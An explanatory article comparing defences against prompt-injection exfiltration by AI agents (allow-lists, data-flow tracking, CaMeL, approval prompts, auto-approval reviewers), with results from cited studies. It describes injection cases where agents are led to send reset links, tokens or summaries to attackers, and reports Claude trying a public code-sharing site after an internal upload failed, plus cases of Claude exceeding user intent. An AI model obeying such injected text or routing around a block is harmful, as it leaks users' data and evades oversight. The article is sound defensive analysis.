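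Filters are more useful against careless leaks, because nobody is trying to disguise the secret. A filter could easily catch an API key in an old thread that the agent is about to forward.

#### Destination allow-lists

An allow-list checks a message's recipients and not its content, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the request or disguising the secret. The check has to cover every way of adding a recipient, including blind copies, calendar invitations and forwarding rules.

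The drawback is that Priya doesn't get her summary until the user adds her to the list. This hardly matters for an agent that sends a weekly report to the same five people, but a general email assistant deals with new people all the time. Allowing only people the user has written to is safer than allowing everyone who appears in the mailbox, which would include the attacker, who sent one of the messages. The list should also contain full addresses, since allowing the whole domain of a free email provider would let the agent send to anyone with an account there.

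Data sent to an allowed destination can still leak if the attacker can read it there. An allow-list that included GitHub would have permitted the leak to a public repository in Invariant Labs' demonstration. A shared document, a mailing list or a file-sharing service where the attacker has an account poses the same problem. The list should name specific repositories, documents or accounts, and the software should check who can currently read them.

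In Claude Code, the software that reviews the agent's actions checks whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted repository, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one incident inside the company, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewing software blocked it.

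An allow-list also restricts only the destination, but authorisation depends on the secret too. Once Priya is on the list, the agent can send her the reset link, not just the summary.

#### Data-flow tracking

Data-flow tracking labels each value with its origin and carries that label to anything derived from it. This matters because the danger of a piece of text can depend on how it is used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if an instruction in it determines who receives an email.

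A simple rule is that the recipient's address must come from the user. The attacker's address came from an email, so the software stops the reset link without having to recognise it as a secret. Priya's address also came from an email, and the software can't tell that hers is legitimate, so it has to ask before sending the summary. If the user had typed her address, the summary could have gone out immediately, even though she wasn't on any list. Under a stricter rule, the software would also track who may read the content. It would then ask about the summary even if the user had typed her address, because Priya never received the email that contained the plan.

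Tracking a value through a language model is hard. Ordinary programs copy values between named variables, but a model reads its whole context and writes new text, leaving no reliable record of which parts of the context influenced the output. If a tracker assumes that all of it did, it will raise many false alarms.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with an earlier system called FIDES. In 140 cases where the untrusted data had not affected the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 cases where the data had affected the action indirectly, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed three. But NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 cases in another harmless set, which involved several sources or overlapping topics. Its developers ran the comparison, so an independent test might be less favourable to it.

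#### Splitting the agent

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by splitting the agent in two, as Willison proposed in 2023. A planner chooses the tool calls based on the user's request and has no access to the mail. The mail goes to a reader that cannot call tools.

For the request about Ariel's plan, the planner would plan to fetch the relevant messages, have the reader find the designer's address and write a summary, and then send the summary. The attacker's text never reaches the planner, so that text can't add a search for reset links or a second email.

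But the attacker may still influence what the reader returns. If the reader processes the attacker's message alongside Ariel's, it might return the attacker's address as the designer's. The attacker would then receive the marketing plan, though not the reset link, because nobody asked the reader to look at the message containing it. This is a much smaller loss, but a split agent still needs a rule about recipients to prevent it.

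### Defence results in *The Framing Gap*

*The Framing Gap* used an agent running Llama 3.1 8B to test several of these defences against its reframed pages, which made sending a secret token look like a routine step.

| Defence | Reframed attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channels | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |
| Planner and reader split | 0% |

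With separate input channels, the developer puts the web page in a part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data. SecAlign also trains the model to ignore instructions in that part. To check that SecAlign was working, the researchers tried a standard, obvious injection. The ordinary model obeyed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. SecAlign was built for this kind of attack, and its protection did not extend to requests that looked like part of the task.

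SecAlign has also done poorly against attackers who adapt to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which optimised attacks succeeded about 46% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on another.

#### Variation between runs

The percentages in the table correspond to 17, 31 and 26 leaks in 80 trials, and each defence had only one run, which is too little evidence to conclude that SecAlign makes agents less safe. The paper's two identical GPT-4o runs differed by 13 trials out of 160, or 8 percentage points, though the paper describes this as a swing of about 13 points.

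The 11-point difference between SecAlign and no defence could therefore easily be due to chance. The 18-point difference for separate channels is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single run on eight pages, and results varied greatly with a page's wording. It is safer to conclude that neither defence came close to preventing the leaks.

#### Zeros that follow from the definition

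The allow-list's 0% leak rate is true by definition. A leak meant that the token went to any host other than the trusted one, and the allow-list blocked every request to those hosts.

The split's 0% also follows largely from its design. The reader never had the token, so it could not leak it, and the planner never saw the attacker's page. The paper mentions one slip by the planner in 100 trials, although its results list no leaks for the split. Such a slip would have been an ordinary model mistake, since no injected text could have reached the planner.

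These zeros are still encouraging because they don't depend on how the attacker words the request. However, they don't measure how much useful work an agent can do under either defence. The allow-list blocks legitimate requests to other hosts, and the paper did not measure how often this would matter. The split preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness, but only in the sense that nine of ten summaries of clean pages named the main people or things on the page. Summarising also suits the split particularly well, because the plan is the same whatever the page contains.

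#### Only one step

The agent in these tests took a single action. A real agent may try another route when software blocks its first attempt, or send a secret in pieces over several messages. An allow-list would block every piece sent to an outside address, but a content filter might recognise none of them. Testing only one action also makes the split look more effective than it would otherwise, because the planner never had to change its plan after learning something new.

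#### Better instructions and a separate detector

The researchers also rewrote GPT-4o's confidentiality policy to list the ways the page might ask for the token and to forbid sending it "in any form". Leaks fell from 31.9% to none in 120 trials. When they kept the list but removed "in any form", the leak rate was 48.8%. A developer can easily add such a sentence, but its effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

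A separate model did better. Its only job was to judge whether a page asked for a secret, and it flagged the reframed pages in all 80 checks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. The researchers had told it what to look for, so it would probably do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the planner and reader split with data-flow tracking. The planner writes its whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any untrusted text. For the request about Ariel's plan, a simplified version might be:

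```python
message = get_latest_message(sender="Ariel")
address = ask_reader("Find the designer's email address.", message)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the marketing plan.", message)
send_message(to=address, body=summary)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program:

1. It fetches Ariel's message and stores it in a variable that the planner cannot see.
2. It gives the message to the reader, which returns an address and a summary.
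3. It labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
4. Before calling `send_message`, it runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

The program shows which values go into each step, so the interpreter does not have to infer what influenced the model. The interpreter treats the address as depending on Ariel's message because the program passed that message to the reader. A policy could then require the user's approval for any recipient whose address came from an email.

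#### Checking the plan before it runs

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL by checking the plan before the agent calls any tool. Their software converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take, then tests rules such as this one:

```text
AG(call_send_direct_msg -> recipient_trusted)
```

`AG` means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient wherever the plan sends a direct message. The software ranks values by origin. Values written into the plan are the most trusted, followed by those from the user, from outside tools and from the reader. A value derived from several others takes the least trusted label among them.

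A similar rule for email would reject the plan above, because the address comes from the reader. The software would show the planner which path broke the rule, and the planner could add a step that asks the user. Finding the problem this early avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step. But the method handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe plans.

#### The cost in completed tasks

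CaMeL appears to reduce task completion only modestly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but processed nearly three times as much text.

CaMeL lowers task completion further when the work is more demanding. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Models that are better at planning seem to cope better with having to write the plan in advance.

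Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to anticipate pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting, where an average plan needed 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% when only the first attempt counted.

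The worst result comes from *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks that often change as the agent works. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL there with any model, but no tasks were completed either. The lack of successful attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection, because an agent that does nothing can't leak anything. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools, which may partly explain why it completed no tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks did much worse on its tasks.

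Another likely reason is that some tasks cannot be planned without reading the untrusted text. A planner can prepare for an email that might contain a meeting request by writing one branch that adds the meeting to the calendar and another that does nothing. But if the user asks the agent to deal with whatever Ariel wants, the planner can't know which tools it will need. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence, and the usual solution is to ask the user.

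#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL also has a gap when agents delegate to each other. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions for a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated this text as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

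The solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately. The receiving planner receives only the instructions, and the interpreter blocks tool results from entering them. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the 112 professional tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

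CaMeL had little left to prevent on the strongest models, which these averages don't show. Without it, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so the results may not hold against an attacker who keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. CaMeL should hold up better because the attack never reaches its planner, whereas those defences relied on models or filters to recognise an attack.

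CaMeL therefore makes most sense for predictable work that involves valuable credentials, such as processing invoices. A general email assistant would probably lose too much useful work under it.

#### Simpler checks on tool calls

Some defences can be added to an existing agent without redesigning it. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments are allowed. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small model, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around Progent succeeded no more often. But the share of completed tasks also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

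*INFUSE* (2026) found an even larger drop in completed work on command-line tasks, where Progent reduced it by 64–75% on three of four models. A simplified check inspired by CaMeL caused a smaller drop but barely changed the attack success rate. This check controlled which commands could run without hiding untrusted text from the model, so the result is only limited evidence about the full system. But it suggests that copying one part of CaMeL may not bring much of the benefit.

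### Asking a person first

The user can often settle questions that software can't. In the example, the user knows that Ariel mentioned a designer and can approve Priya's address in a few seconds. If the attacker's address appeared instead, the user might notice that something was wrong.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agents ask users to approve actions as they happen. None automatically checked whether each action matched the user's intent, although researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

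#### What MCP asks clients to show

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications should make clear which tools the model can use, show when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. Clients should also let the user see a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends these measures but does not require them. In April 2025, Willison suggested that developers treat each "SHOULD" in this part of the specification as a "MUST". The July 2026 revision kept the previous version's wording.

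The specification also leaves the design of the prompt to the application. A client could follow the recommendation to show the inputs and still make them hard to read, as with the WhatsApp message whose stolen text was outside the visible part of the box. For an email, a useful prompt would show every recipient's full address, the complete message and the names of any attachments.

#### Evidence of habitual approval

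Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% given in its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment in the newer report is better evidence on that question.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

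The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose credentials were at risk. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automatic alternative. But other studies support the results. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to decide sensibly.

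#### Would fewer, better prompts work?

Asking people may still be useful despite these results. Most of the prompts were about routine commands, and a user who had to make only a few important decisions might pay more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans mainly because they want the work done differently, but they are at least reading the plans.

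Reducing the number of prompts would probably not be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompts also need to contain the information that matters.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 80 volunteers, who each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so neither an allow-list nor a standard approval prompt would reveal the problem.

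| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

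Giving people better information more than halved the share of unsafe requests they approved. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising those facts around what the action would do may have helped further, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Real users might do worse, because unsafe requests are much rarer outside a test and people may stop expecting them. Each volunteer also saw only 12 requests, so the study does not show whether the better prompts would still work after 50.

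The better prompts took about twice as long to read, which is another reason to show fewer of them. At 33 seconds each, three prompts a day would take less than two minutes, but 50 would take nearly half an hour, which few people would accept for long.

#### Approval only for new recipients

An email agent can reduce the number of prompts by asking only when a recipient is new. It could reply to regular correspondents without interruption, and the user would see a prompt for Priya. Most attackers would be new recipients too, so the prompts would appear where they are most useful. Each prompt should show where the address came from, such as "from Ariel's email of this morning". The software should take this from its own records, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction might give a convincing but false explanation.

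The user also has to decide what the approval covers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. Approving Priya for one summary should not automatically allow the agent to send her anything in future. But if the software asks every time the agent sends her something, the user will soon start ignoring the prompts.

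None of these studies tested requiring approval only for new recipients, so its benefit is inferred from the evidence on prompts in general. The rule would also miss the auditor's file, or a password in a thread that the agent forwards to a colleague, though a content filter might catch the password. For cases like the file, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each document. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one of the agents tested.

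#### Drafts

The agent can also write drafts and leave the user to send them. The user then has to approve every message, but can read and correct each one in a familiar mail program. People may well read a draft in their own name more carefully than a permission prompt, although none of these studies compared the two.

Drafts suit someone who sends a few important emails a day. With 60 routine replies, the user would probably start sending them without reading, and a password far down a quoted thread is easy to miss even in a single draft. Drafts also don't work for an agent that has to reply while the user is asleep.

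#### Letting a model approve

Many products let users avoid constant prompts by having a second model decide which actions to allow. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises this approach because users may have little or no control over how the model decides. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so an injected email can't reach it directly and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. By default, it trusts only the user's current project, but users can add other destinations. It has instructions never to approve sending secrets outside. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved.

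In earlier tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the real cases it missed, it usually flagged the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which seems a small drawback. Anthropic has since improved it, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
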